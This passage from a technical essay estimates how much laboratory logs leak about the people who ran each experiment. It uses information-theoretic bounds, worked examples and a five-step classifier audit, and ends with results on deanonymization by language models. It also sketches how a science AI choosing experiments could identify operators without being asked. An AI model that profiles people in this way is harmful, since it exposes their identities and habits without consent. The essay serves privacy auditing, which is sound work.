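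Time zones explain some of the worldwide result, because those timestamps were all in universal time. Schmitt and colleagues sorted the users into five groups by weekly pattern. The groups differed mainly in when people were inactive, and probably corresponded to time zones. Knowing someone's group could make a correct guess at most five times as likely, so it accounts for at most 2.3 of the 6.9 bits. The Danish participants shared a time zone and had similar school timetables, yet matching them was still 45 times as accurate as chance.

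Typing is even more distinctive. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to recognise people by when they press and release keys, using data from more than 185,000 people who each copied out 15 sentences. The best system had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards, which means it can be set to reject 3.33% of true matches and accept 3.33% of false ones. At that setting, if two samples are equally likely to come from the same person or from different people, its answer provides 0.79 of the 1 bit needed to tell which.

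Finding one person among many is harder. At a setting that wrongly matches only 1% of strangers, the same system misses 12% of true matches. A search through 15,000 strangers would still produce about 150 false matches.

These results are a poor guide to laboratory logs. A typical sentence in the competition had 48 keystrokes, which gave 96 timings plus the identity of each key. A dispenser run has only a few timings that depend on the operator. Even when an operator types a label, most laboratory software presumably saves only the finished text, not the timing of each key.

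Each typist also typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, so the systems may have partly recognised the keyboard or the person's mood that day. In a laboratory, errors from a worn pipette can similarly be mistaken for those of an unsteady hand.

Typing habits also change. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. The most accurate of four methods had an equal error rate of 14.6% when it compared samples from the same week and 25.5% when the samples were seven weeks apart. By the conversion used above, the information in each answer fell from 0.40 bits to 0.18. All four methods got worse with every additional week. In an archive that spans years, an old profile would become less useful, although an observer who saw every week could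 keep updating it.

The phone records are closer to laboratory logs because they contain separate events and because 45-minute slots were precise enough to match people. But Schmitt and colleagues knew that each record belonged to one person. In a laboratory log without names or pseudonyms, an observer must first work out which runs belong together. People also open their phones whenever they like, dozens of times a day, while laboratory staff share instruments, wait for each other and follow the timing of the experiment.

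Identification would be easier in a laboratory in some ways. The example laboratory has only 16 candidates, and an operator who always books the microscope on Tuesday evenings would be easy to recognise from very few records.

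## How leakage adds up over thousands of experiments

A single record usually leaks a fraction of a bit about the operator, but an archive contains thousands of records. Multiplying the leakage per run by the number of runs can give an absurd total. The start times in the example laboratory leak 0.53 bits per run, so 10,000 runs by one unknown person would seem to leak 5,300 bits, even though identifying that person takes only 4 bits.

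The true total leakage depends mainly on the kind of secret. Leakage about a fixed secret with a limited number of possible values, such as who is behind a pseudonym, levels off. Leakage about a fixed quantity on a continuous scale, such as someone's average pipetting error, keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Leakage about something that changes from run to run, such as who was at the bench, can grow in proportion to the number of runs.

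### A fixed secret with a limited number of values

Suppose an observer of the example laboratory's coded records wants to identify operator K. K's roughly 625 runs can together leak at most 4 bits about K's identity.

Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, derived how fast leakage approaches such a limit. They assume that the observer knows the channel, which stays the same across runs, and that the runs are independent given the operator. Mutual information then approaches the entropy of the operator's identity, and maximal leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of possible operators. With 16 equally likely operators, both limits are 4 bits.

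In both cases the gap to the limit shrinks exponentially at the same rate. That rate is the *Chernoff information* between the two operators whose records are most alike, because the observer needs the most experiments to tell those two apart.

For two operators whose records have probabilities P(y) and Q(y), Chernoff information is:

C = −min over λ from 0 to 1 of log₂ Σ_y P(y)^λ Q(y)^(1−λ)

The sum measures how much the two sets of records overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes C zero bits, and 0 if no record could come from both people, which makes C infinite. If a name field is always right, for example, the sum is 0 and one run is enough to tell the two people apart.

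The overlap also limits how often an observer guesses wrong. If the two operators are equally likely, the best strategy is to name whichever one makes the record more probable. This fails with probability ½ Σ min(P, Q). The smaller of two numbers is never more than P^λ Q^(1−λ), so the overlap sum can replace the minimum. Over n independent runs the sum is multiplied by itself n times, which gives:

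Chance of error ≤ ½ × 2^(−nC)

To get this below 1%, n must be at least log₂ 50 / C, or 5.64 / C.

If two operators make errors on 1% and 2% of their runs, the overlap is smallest at λ = 0.47, where the sum is 0.99913, so C is 0.00126 bits and the observer needs about 4,500 runs. If two people's pipetting follows normal distributions with the same average but a spread of 0.5% for one and 1% for the other, C is 0.169 bits and 34 measurements are enough.

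| Difference between two operators | Chernoff information | Runs or measurements for at most 1% error | Calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1% or 2% of runs | 0.00126 bits | 4,500 | about 3,100 |
| Pipetting spread of 0.5% or 1% | 0.169 bits | 34 | about 24 |
| Starts before ten on 90% or 10% of runs | 0.737 bits | 8 | 5 |

The last column is lower because the formula gives a number of runs that is guaranteed to be enough, rather than the minimum needed. At a 1% error rate, at least 0.92 of the 1 bit that distinguishes the two people has leaked.

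In the first case, an observer who had only the error counts from K's 625 runs would still choose the wrong person about 15% of the time. The spread of K's pipetting is far more revealing, because one run can contain hundreds of measured volumes.

These calculations use the error bound because the theorem itself describes the long run. Wu and colleagues warn that their upper and lower limits are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations.

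Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024) extended the result to a wide class of measures, including min-entropy leakage and many forms of g-leakage, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*. The gap shrinks at least as fast as the Chernoff rate for all of these measures, so a designer can't slow the leak in the long run by choosing a different one.

They also studied what one observer learns from a particular series of records. More records leak more on average, but an individual record can be misleading and reduce what the observer has learned. In their example, a survey asks whether people have a criminal record and reverses one answer in six at random. Half of the participants have a criminal record. After a "no", the observer is 83% sure that a participant doesn't have one. If a second, independently altered copy of the answer is "yes", the observer is back at 50%. Similarly,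 an early start time followed by a late one leaves the observer where they began.

### Operators with identical records

Total leakage sometimes levels off below the entropy of the secret. If the observer sees only whether K's runs started before ten, all eight early starters produce the same mix of records. Five runs are enough to place K in the right group with under 1% error, but 5,000 more would not narrow the list of eight, so the leakage never exceeds 1 bit.

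Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, give a formula for what remains unknown after unlimited observations. We put secrets with identical records into groups, and if all N secrets were equally likely at first, the uncertainty that remains is:

Σ over groups of (|B| / N) log₂ |B|

where |B| is the number of secrets in a group. Two groups of eight leave 3 bits. If only three of the 16 operators were indistinguishable and the rest each had a distinctive pattern, just 0.30 bits would remain, so 3.70 would eventually leak.

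Backes and Köpf used the formula to test *blinding*, a common protection for secret keys. An attacker can often learn a key by measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt chosen messages. Blinding multiplies each message by a fresh random number before decryption and removes its effect afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows what value the computer was decrypting.

In the circuit the researchers analysed, blinding slowed the leak but didn't stop it. The first timing revealed almost half of the information about the key. Later timings revealed less, but enough of them together revealed the whole key. The researchers calculated this for short keys and assumed the pattern continues for longer ones. They also assumed perfectly accurate timing, so a real attacker would need more timings.

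Adding randomness to laboratory records has the same weakness. Suppose a designer replaces 80% of the "before ten" entries with coin tosses. The leakage per run falls from 0.53 bits to 0.019, but early starters still have "before ten" on 58% of their runs, against 42% for late starters. By the Chernoff bound, 302 runs are enough to tell the groups apart with at most 1% error, and K has done 625.

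Deleting the start times would lower the limit, and so would changing them so that all operators had the same pattern. Adding noise lowers the limit only if it makes some operators' records exactly alike.

### A quantity on a continuous scale

A longer series of measurements can give an ever more precise estimate of a person's average pipetting error, so there is no fixed point at which the leakage has to stop.

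The variance formula for one measurement extends easily to many. With the total variance set to 1, operators contribute their share, r, and everything else contributes 1 − r. Averaging n independent measurements by the same person leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by n. The information about that person's effect becomes:

I = ½ log₂(1 + nr / (1 − r))

The table uses r = 5%, the median share in the study of mice in three laboratories.

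| Measurements by one person | Leakage about that person's effect | Per-measurement leakage × n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 bits | 0.037 bits |
| 100 | 1.3 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.9 bits | 37 bits |
| 10,000 | 4.5 bits | 370 bits |

Once the number of measurements is large, quadrupling it adds only 1 bit. Each bit halves the width of the range in which the effect probably lies, so after 10,000 measurements that range is about 1/23 of its original width.

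The formula also limits how much an average can reveal about who someone is. With one measurement from each of K's 625 runs, the limit is 2.5 bits, so the average alone can't fully identify K among 16 people, which takes 4 bits. At 10,000 measurements, the limit exceeds 4 bits and is no longer useful.

Most habits need more than one number to describe them. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, derived the general pattern. For d numbers, or parameters, and n independent observations, the information grows like:

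(d/2) log₂ n + c

The constant c does not depend on n. Each parameter therefore contributes ½ log₂ n, as the average pipetting error did.

Only parameters that the records can determine count towards d. If a log shows only the sum of an operator's delay and a machine's delay, the two delays count as one parameter. *Measurement-limited learning of conformational heterogeneity in cryo-electron microscopy* (2026), a study of how much microscope images reveal about the shapes of molecules, uses the same kind of approximation, with one term for each identifiable direction in which the parameters can vary.

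### What a microscope archive reveals about decisions

This makes it possible to estimate how much an AI could learn from the microscope archive about how people run experiments. Kalinin and colleagues sorted the 39,704 measurements from manual sessions into eight kinds of decision. The decision pattern is a table of the probability of each decision given the previous one. Each of its eight rows has seven free probabilities, because the row must sum to 1, so the table has up to 56 parameters.

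Clarke and Barron's leading term gives 28 × log₂ 39,704, or 428 bits. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the constant and counts every measurement as evidence about every row. The row for what follows a zoom, for example, can be learned only from measurements that follow a zoom.

Clarke and Ghosal (2010), in *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension*, give the expansion with its constant:

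I ≈ (p/2) log₂(n / 2πe) + ∫ π(θ) log₂( √det F(θ) / π(θ) ) dθ

Here p is the number of parameters, θ stands for their values and π(θ) is the prior. F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the observations.

We can apply this to each row separately. Retries made up 18.8% of the measurements, relocations 8.9%, the two kinds of spectroscopy 63.2% together, and the other four kinds of decision the remaining 9.1%. In the calculation below, we split the 63.2% evenly between the two kinds of spectroscopy and the 9.1% evenly among the other four kinds, and we use a prior under which every possible row of probabilities is equally likely.

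| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading term, using all measurements for every row | 428 bits |
| Leading term, using only the measurements relevant to each row | 319 bits |
| After dividing n by 2πe, or about 17 | 204 bits |
| After adding the term for the prior and Fisher information | 226 bits |

So an observer who started with no idea of the pattern could learn roughly 226 bits about it from the archive. Clarke and Ghosal show that the Jeffreys prior gives the most information in the long run, but using it would raise the estimate only to about 237 bits. An observer who already knew how people use such microscopes would learn less.

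Most of this information comes from the early records. Doubling the archive would add 28 bits, half a bit for each parameter, so withholding half of the records would protect very little of the pattern.

The estimate comes from a model that assumes each decision depends only on the one before. The fitted table reproduces how often each kind of decision occurs to within 1.3 percentage points, but almost any table fitted this way would do the same, so the match doesn't show that earlier decisions are irrelevant. If the last two decisions mattered, the model would need up to 448 parameters, and there could be far more to learn. Clarke and Ghosal's work also suggests caution about adding parameters freely, because the approximation needs the amount of data to grow much faster than the number of parameters.

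A more serious problem is that some of the 226 bits reflect the sample and the condition of the microscope's tip, which also affect what an operator does next. Kalinin and colleagues found 359 abrupt changes in calibration that might mark a new tip. They also found that the longest 5% of runs of consecutive adjustments approached 50 adjustments for aluminium scandium nitride but were much shorter for lead-based materials. Because most records don't identify the material, nobody can subtract these influences and calculate how many bits are about the operators.

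### A secret that changes with every run

Metadata can reveal at most 4 bits about one person's identity. If the laboratory chooses an operator at random for each of 10,000 runs, the limit rises to 40,000 bits because each run's operator has to be identified separately.

Log A, whose name field is right half the time, leaks 1.05 bits about each run, or about 10,500 bits over 10,000 runs. An observer who believes the name field will name the right person for about 5,000 runs, compared with the 625 expected from blind guessing. Min-entropy leakage also adds up, reaching 30,000 bits, but the chance of naming the right person for every run is still only 1 in 2^10,000.

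If one person had done all the runs, the same log could leak only 4 bits. The Chernoff bound, applied to each of the 15 wrong names, shows that 23 runs are enough to identify that person with at most 1% error.

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) distinguishes these two arrangements using Crowds, a system for sending messages anonymously. Messages from different senders each have their own secret, but if a connection fails and the same sender tries again, an eavesdropper gets a second observation of the same secret. A retry in a laboratory has the same effect, provided the same operator carries it out.

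Real staffing falls in between. Suppose one randomly chosen operator does all ten of a day's runs. An observer then has 1,000 identities to discover instead of 10,000, so the records can leak at most 4,000 bits about who was working. Although this total is smaller, the observer can identify operators more accurately by choosing the most common name in each day's ten name fields, which will be right about 95% of the time.

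A large total leak can also reveal little about any one session. The typing study of first-year doctors implied that each session leaks about 0.007 bits about which of two times of day it came from. Over 10,000 sessions with independent times, that would add up to about 70 bits, but an observer would still guess the time of day correctly for only 54% of sessions.

### When adding up gives a valid ceiling

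Adding the leakage per run often overestimates the total, but an overestimate is acceptable in a ceiling. Wu and colleagues state the same condition that applied to two fields of one record: once we know the secret, the records must be independent. The proof for mutual information takes one line:

I(X;Y₁…Yₙ) = H(Y₁…Yₙ) − H(Y₁…Yₙ|X) ≤ Σ H(Yᵢ) − Σ H(Yᵢ|X) = Σ I(X;Yᵢ)

The uncertainty about several records together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties, so replacing the first term with that sum cannot lower the result. The second term is exactly equal to the corresponding sum because the records are independent given X. The rule also holds for maximal leakage, but not always for min-entropy leakage, as the example of the laboratory with one very busy operator showed.

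When the two operators have error rates of 1% and 2%, each run leaks 0.00124 bits about which of them is working. Multiplying this by the number of runs gives an upper limit on the total leakage. After 100 runs the limit is 0.12 bits, well below the 1 bit needed to identify the operator with certainty. After about 800 runs it exceeds 1 bit and is no longer useful, because the total can't exceed 1 bit when there are only two operators.

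If each run has its own secret and its record depends only on that secret, the same sum is an upper limit on the total leakage about all the secrets. The sum equals the total if the secrets are also independent, as in Log A, where the total is 10,500 bits.

The condition fails when something unrecorded affects several runs at once. Suppose a designer disguises start times by shifting all of an operator's runs by the same random number of hours. Half of the operators always start at nine, and the others start at nine or at two in the afternoon with equal probability. A single shifted time leaks nothing about which kind of operator it came from, so the separate leakages sum to zero. But if two of an operator's shifted times differ, that operator must have variable hours, so a pair of times leaks 0.31 bits on average.

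The designer can fix the calculation by including the shift in the secret, which raises the ceiling. This works because the times are independent once we know both the operator and the shift.

Rakotonirina and Köpf's *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* studies attackers who compare timings in this way. An unknown constant delay doesn't affect the difference between two timings, so attackers don't need to know it. In one example, the differences reveal an entire secret key. In another, they reveal nothing, although the absolute timings would show how many ones the key contains. A constant delay can therefore give good protection or none, depending on whether the information is in the absolute timings or the differences.

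Dependence can also reduce leakage. The microscope archive includes 7,309 series in which the instrument repeated the same program at the same spot, the longest with 4,096 measurements. An operator may have started such a series with only one decision, so counting the longest as 4,096 observations of how people decide would be wrong.

Shared errors have a similar effect on averages. Suppose the operator accounts for 5% of the variance, as before, but another 5% comes from a random error shared by all 100 measurements in a batch. Then 10,000 measurements leak 3.2 bits about the operator's effect instead of 4.5. More measurements from the same batches would add little leakage, because they would contain the same errors.

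### When people change

The weekly typing tests showed that as people's habits change, old records become less informative about them. The total leakage can still increase, because changing habits also mean there is more to find out.

Suppose one person's measurement error takes a new random value each month, and the archive has 250 measurements from each of 40 months. With r = 5%, each month's records leak 1.9 bits about that month's error, for a total of 76 bits. If the error had never changed, the same 10,000 measurements would have leaked 4.5 bits in total. However, all 4.5 bits would be about the person's current error, compared with only 1.9 bits when the error changes monthly.

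Real changes are usually more gradual, and a few parameters may describe them well. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a result comparable to Clarke and Barron's for dependent data whose behaviour changes over time. The result requires the observer's set of possible models to include the true source of the data. For example, if an operator's errors shrink steadily with practice, a model with a starting value and a rate of improvement might be enough, and leakage about those two numbers could still grow slowly. A model that treated the errors as constant would miss the improvement.

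### When the AI chooses the experiments

So far the observer has only read records, but a science AI that chooses experiments can also influence which records it receives next. Some experiments reveal more about the operator than others.

Backes and Köpf compare attackers who don't know which messages a computer is processing, attackers who know the messages and attackers who choose them. From the same number of observations, each can learn at least as much as the one before, and sometimes more. Their example with four keys and two messages also works with four operators and two tasks. Operators 1 and 2 are slow at loading plates, operators 2 and 3 are slow at mixing solutions, and the record shows only whether a task was slow.

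If the task for each run is chosen at random and the observer doesn't know which it was, operators 1 and 3 both look slow half the time. No number of runs will tell them apart, so half a bit of the original 2 bits stays hidden. An observer who knows the task for each run will eventually identify the operator, and one who can choose the tasks needs only two runs, one of each task.

Rakotonirina and Köpf show how large the advantage can be when a secret has many separate parts. An attacker who can vary the timing of one part while holding the others constant can recover the parts one by one, so the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of exponentially. Experimenters also routinely change one factor at a time, so an AI could gain some of this advantage without anyone asking it to study the operators.

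Adaptive choice also affects how a designer should calculate a ceiling on leakage. Suppose each available experiment shows whether the same unknown operator, one of 16 candidates, belongs to a particular group. The AI first tests a group of eight, then four of the eight remaining candidates, then two of the remaining four, then one of the last two. Each answer halves the list, so four experiments leak all 4 bits about the operator's identity.

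However, the later experiments appear less revealing under the original prior. A test for a group of four out of 16 gives 0.81 bits, a test for two gives 0.54 and a test for one gives 0.34. Adding these to the first experiment's 1 bit gives 2.7 bits, well below the true leakage. The sum is not a valid upper bound because the AI used earlier results to choose each later experiment.

Adding capacities avoids the mistake, because an experiment's capacity is the most it can leak under any prior, including the probabilities the AI holds after the previous run. If each record depends only on the operator and the chosen experiment, n runs leak at most n times the capacity of the most revealing experiment available. In this example, the limit is 4 × 1 = 4 bits.

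An AI could choose revealing experiments without an elaborate plan. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) shows that, under certain conditions, always choosing the next measurement expected to give the most information is as good as any other strategy in the long run.

For a continuous quantity, choosing better experiments lets the AI learn more from the first measurements, but leakage normally grows just as slowly afterward. Suppose the AI could switch from measurements in which operators account for 5% of the variance to ones in which they account for 34%, as in the balanced tail test. Then 1,000 measurements would leak 4.5 bits instead of 2.9. The AI would need nearly 10,000 of the original measurements to learn as much.

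## Estimating leakage from real logs

The calculations so far started from a known channel or a published share of variance. A laboratory estimating leakage from its own logs usually has neither, but it has past records and a roster of who did each run. It can use these to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the operator from the logs.

### An audit in five steps

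Suppose the example laboratory's 10,000 runs cover 50 weeks, and on each weekday four of the 16 operators do ten runs each.

1. Choose the secret and the fields. Here the secret is who did each run. The auditor uses exactly the fields that the AI would receive, and takes the correct answers from the roster.
2. Split the archive by date. The auditor trains several classifiers on weeks 1–30, picks the best one using weeks 31–40, and leaves weeks 41–50 untouched.
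3. Test the chosen classifier once, on the 2,000 runs from the last ten weeks.
4. Convert its accuracy into bits.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the operators' names shuffled at random. The classifier should now be right about one time in 16. If it does clearly better, the audit has a fault. Someone may have used the test runs to decide which fields to keep, for example.

Zheng and Benjamini (2016) warn in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* that testing a classifier on its training data makes it look much better than it is. A random split would cause a milder version of the same problem, because runs from one day would land in both the training and test sets. The classifier could then recognise the day, perhaps from a temporary calibration fault, instead of the person.

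With the roster, the auditor already knows how each operator works, but the AI may not. The audit therefore measures how much leaks to an observer who has that knowledge.

### From accuracy to bits

If the classifier identifies the right operator on 50% of the test runs, as often as Log A's name field did, the same calculation shows that the logs have at least 3 bits of min-entropy leakage.

For mutual information, the auditor can use Fano's inequality, which also works in reverse: a known error rate e gives a lower limit on the information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. Someone who has the classifier's guess can first ask whether it is right, and the answer has an entropy of h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1−e) log₂(1/(1−e)). If the guess is wrong, at most m − 1 of the m operators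 remain. The classifier worked only from the record, so its guess can't contain more information about the operator than the record does. This gives:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − h(e) − e log₂(m − 1)

With 16 equally likely operators and an error rate of 50%, the limit is 4 − 1 − 1.95 = 1.05 bits.

This limit is exact only when the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other operators, as in Log A. If every wrong guess were still someone from the right eight-person shift, the guesses would carry 1.60 bits at the same accuracy. Zheng and Benjamini note that Fano's limit can vastly underestimate the mutual information, and that many researchers calculate it from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true answer receives each guess. With 16 operators, that table has 256 cells, which is a lot to estimate from 2,000 runs.

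A classifier that outputs probabilities can also give a lower bound on the leakage. Apart from sampling error, its average log-loss on the test runs can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the logs. If the loss is 2.6 bits, the logs leak at least 1.4 of the 4 bits.

A classifier's accuracy means little unless the auditor knows how evenly the operators shared the work. If one operator did half of the runs, a classifier that always named that person would be right half the time, and both conversions would correctly give zero leakage. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which only 10% of records belong to a model's training data, so an attacker who always answers "not a member" is 90% accurate.

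### Sampling error

The 50% is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs. A cautious auditor converts the lower end of its 95% confidence interval.

| Test data treated as | Interval for accuracy | Mutual information, at least | Min-entropy leakage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 50% | 1.05 bits | 3 bits |
| 2,000 independent runs | 47.8–52.2% | 0.96 bits | 2.94 bits |
| 200 independent days' work | 43.1–56.9% | 0.79 bits | 2.78 bits |

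The last row is the safest for this laboratory. An operator does ten runs a day under similar conditions, so the classifier may well get all ten right or all ten wrong. In that extreme case, the test contains only 200 separate pieces of evidence.

### Why counting overstates the leak

An auditor could skip the classifier, count how often each operator produced each record, and put those frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This estimate is too high on average, because even if all 16 operators had identical habits, some would by chance have more Tuesday morning runs than others, and the formula counts every such difference as information.

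Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate size of the error for r possible secrets, s possible records and n independent runs. Converted to bits, it is:

Overestimate ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2)

Bâ's example compares three age groups of drivers with four levels of insurance claim. With 100 drivers, the overestimate is about three times the true value, and the remedy is to subtract it.

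The table applies the formula to the example laboratory's 10,000 runs. It assumes start times are spread evenly over the week and are independent of the operator, so the true leak is zero.

| Start time recorded as | Possible entries | Average apparent leak | Correction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after ten | 2 | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Hour of the week | 168 | 0.19 bits | 0.18 bits |
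| Minute of the week | 10,080 | 3.2 bits | 10.9 bits |

The correction works well for the first two rows but fails for the third, where it would give an impossible leak of minus 7.7 bits. Many minutes contain a single run, and a record that occurs once always seems to identify its operator. Bâ considers the correction optional above about 500 observations, but that advice comes from a table with 12 cells, and at one-minute resolution even 10,000 runs are far too few.

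An auditor can at least tell that a negative estimate is wrong. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections on neural network data and got values as low as −3.2 bits from a formula of this kind. When nearly every sample was different, the more sophisticated corrections failed with no such sign of error, because they barely changed the estimate and left it close to its maximum.

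The auditor can correct the estimate without a formula by shuffling. This means reassigning the names at random, recalculating the leak, repeating this 100 times and subtracting the average from the original estimate. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain cells, used this method and counted a result as significant only if it exceeded all 100 shuffled values. In the example laboratory, the auditor should shuffle whole days, because shuffling single runs would break up each operator's ten runs and make chance patterns look rarer than they are.

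According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, this correction is less biased when the true information is low and slightly underestimates it when it is high. With very sparse data the underestimate can be large, so the corrected figure is acceptable as a lower bound on leakage but not as an upper bound. For example, if the minute of the week identified the operator perfectly, counting would give 4 bits, and subtracting the 3.2 bits from the shuffled data would leave only 0.8.

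*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) presents an estimator for cases like this one, with few operators and many records that rarely repeat. It relies on the repeated records. If pairs of runs that started in the same minute of the week share an operator much more often than one time in 16, the minute is informative about the operator. The method needs roughly as many runs as the square root of the number of common records, or about 100 here, because that is around when repeats start to appear.

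An auditor can also test any of these methods on simulated logs that leak a known number of bits. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* ran this kind of test on simulated neurons and found that the uncorrected estimate was too high, but that the error shrank with more data.

### Separating the operator from the instrument

In many laboratories, each person keeps to one instrument or project. Suppose the example laboratory has four instruments, each with its own four operators. The instrument field alone then supplies 2 of the 4 bits, and a classifier using only that field would be right 25% of the time. The other fields only double this accuracy to 50%, so they add 1 bit of min-entropy leakage to the instrument's 2.

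If the AI will see which instrument was used, all 3 bits count as leakage. But the remedy depends on the source of those bits, because deleting the pauses does little good if the classifier was recognising the instrument. The classifier may also have been recognising the season, which helps identify the person because someone hired in June can't have done a run that March.

The auditor can train one classifier to identify the operator from the instrument, project and month, and another from those fields plus the timing and error traces. The improvement in log-loss estimates how much the traces add. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a measure of this kind for testing datasets. The shuffled comparison should swap operator names only among runs with the same instrument, project and month. If only one person has used an instrument, no analysis can separate the operator's effect on the traces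 from the instrument's.

A laboratory that can change its rota has a better option. This one is for four operators, A to D:

| | Instrument 1 | Instrument 2 | Instrument 3 | Instrument 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | A, project 1 | B, project 2 | C, project 3 | D, project 4 |
| Week 2 | B, project 3 | A, project 4 | D, project 1 | C, project 2 |
| Week 3 | C, project 4 | D, project 3 | A, project 2 | B, project 1 |
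| Week 4 | D, project 2 | C, project 1 | B, project 4 | A, project 3 |

Each operator works once with each instrument and once on each project. The auditor trains the classifier on the first three weeks and tests it on the fourth, when each operator has a new instrument and a new project. A classifier that had learned only who used which instrument would therefore name the wrong person. Seasonal differences can't help the classifier either, because all the test runs come from the same week. Accuracy well above one in four should then come from something that stays with the operator across instruments and projects.

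A classifier could still infer the rota by elimination, so it is safer to draw a new random rota every four weeks and test the classifier on a later cycle. Pipettes should stay with the instruments so that the effects of a worn one aren't mistaken for a personal habit. People may make more mistakes on unfamiliar equipment, so their error traces during the rotation may differ from their usual ones.

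### How large a leak an audit can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any method that guarantees a lower bound on mutual information without assumptions about the data's distribution. Suppose the method's bound is correct with at least 99% probability for every distribution. Then, from N independent samples, where N is at least 50, the method will give a bound of at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For 10,000 samples, this limit is 33.8 bits.

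A sample gives little information about how many rare values exist. Suppose 10,000 labels are all different. They could come from an endless supply or from a fixed list of 10 billion, since 10,000 random draws from such a list would contain no repeats about 99.5% of the time. A label from that list can carry at most 33.2 bits, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't guarantee more than that.

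Identifying one of 16 operators takes only 4 bits, so this limit doesn't affect the audit above. It matters for larger secrets, such as the pattern of decisions in the microscope archive, which could leak an estimated 226 bits. Each sample of that secret is a whole archive from a new group of people, and establishing 226 bits without assumptions would take more than 10³² of them. The earlier estimate needed only one archive because it relied on a simple model of how people decide.

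McAllester and Stratos suggest measuring large amounts of information by training one predictor with the record and another without it, then subtracting their losses, as in the estimate for molecule authorship. The difference can be higher or lower than the true amount, because either predictor may be worse than the best possible one.

### What a failed classifier shows

If the classifier in the audit had been right on only 7% of runs, that would not have proved an upper limit on leakage, just as a person's failure to identify the operators would not.

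*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) explains why trying a better classifier doesn't solve the problem. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, every learning method does only as well as random guessing on records it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible relationships between secrets and records. Some methods are certain to approach the best possible accuracy eventually, but there is no guarantee of how close they will be after a given number of examples.

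They also built a case in which a reasonable method fails badly. Each of 10,000 possible records perfectly revealed which of two secrets it belonged to, but neighbouring records always belonged to opposite secrets. A method that classified each record by the majority of its nearest neighbours did worse than guessing over a range of sample sizes. Two operators who took turns would create a similar pattern, with odd run numbers for one and even numbers for the other.

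Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several methods and using the one whose estimate settles with the fewest examples. In one test with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible records, counting frequencies needed about 35,000 examples, while copying the answer from the most similar earlier record needed 333. Copying may suit timing traces, since similar times often come from the same person.

### Information that an observer can use

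A failed classifier does say something about observers with the same abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to an observer, where a method f assigns a probability to each possible secret. With X as the secret and Y as the record, the definitions are:

H_V(X|Y) = lowest average of log₂(1/f(X|Y)) for any f in V

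I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

H_V(X) is the lowest average loss this observer can achieve without the record, so *usable information* is how much the record can lower that loss. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. Suppose each file name contains the operator's name, freshly encrypted for every run. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the mutual information is the full 4 bits, but the usable information for any realistic observer is close to zero. Decrypting the name raises the usable information to 4 bits, although no processing can raise mutual information. Ordinary processing can also raise usable information, by a smaller amount. For example, a simple classifier might learn nothing from raw timestamps but a good deal from the minutes since the shift began.

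*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single records. Its value can be negative, meaning that the observer would have predicted better without the record, as might happen with a label that contains a colleague's name.

Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough, an estimate from a sample is probably close to the true usable information. So if a simple classifier fails to predict the secret, that can support an upper limit on leakage, but only to observers limited to equally simple methods. The guarantee is also loose. For one family of linear predictors of a numerical secret, such as a skill score, it puts an estimate from 10,000 records only within about 0.5 bits of the true value with 95% confidence, even when the inputs and the secret are scaled to a size of at most 1.

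### Language models as auditors

A language model can use clues that a simple classifier can't. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the forum accounts. A language model summarised each account, a similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates for each profile, and further models chose one or declined to answer. The table shows how many people each method found when 99% of its answers had to be right.

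| Method | People found |
|---|---|
| Older method, matching a list of 332 attributes | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 4.4% |
| With GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort | 36.0% |
| With GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort | 45.1% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an audit. They use the same data and model and differ only in the amount of reasoning.

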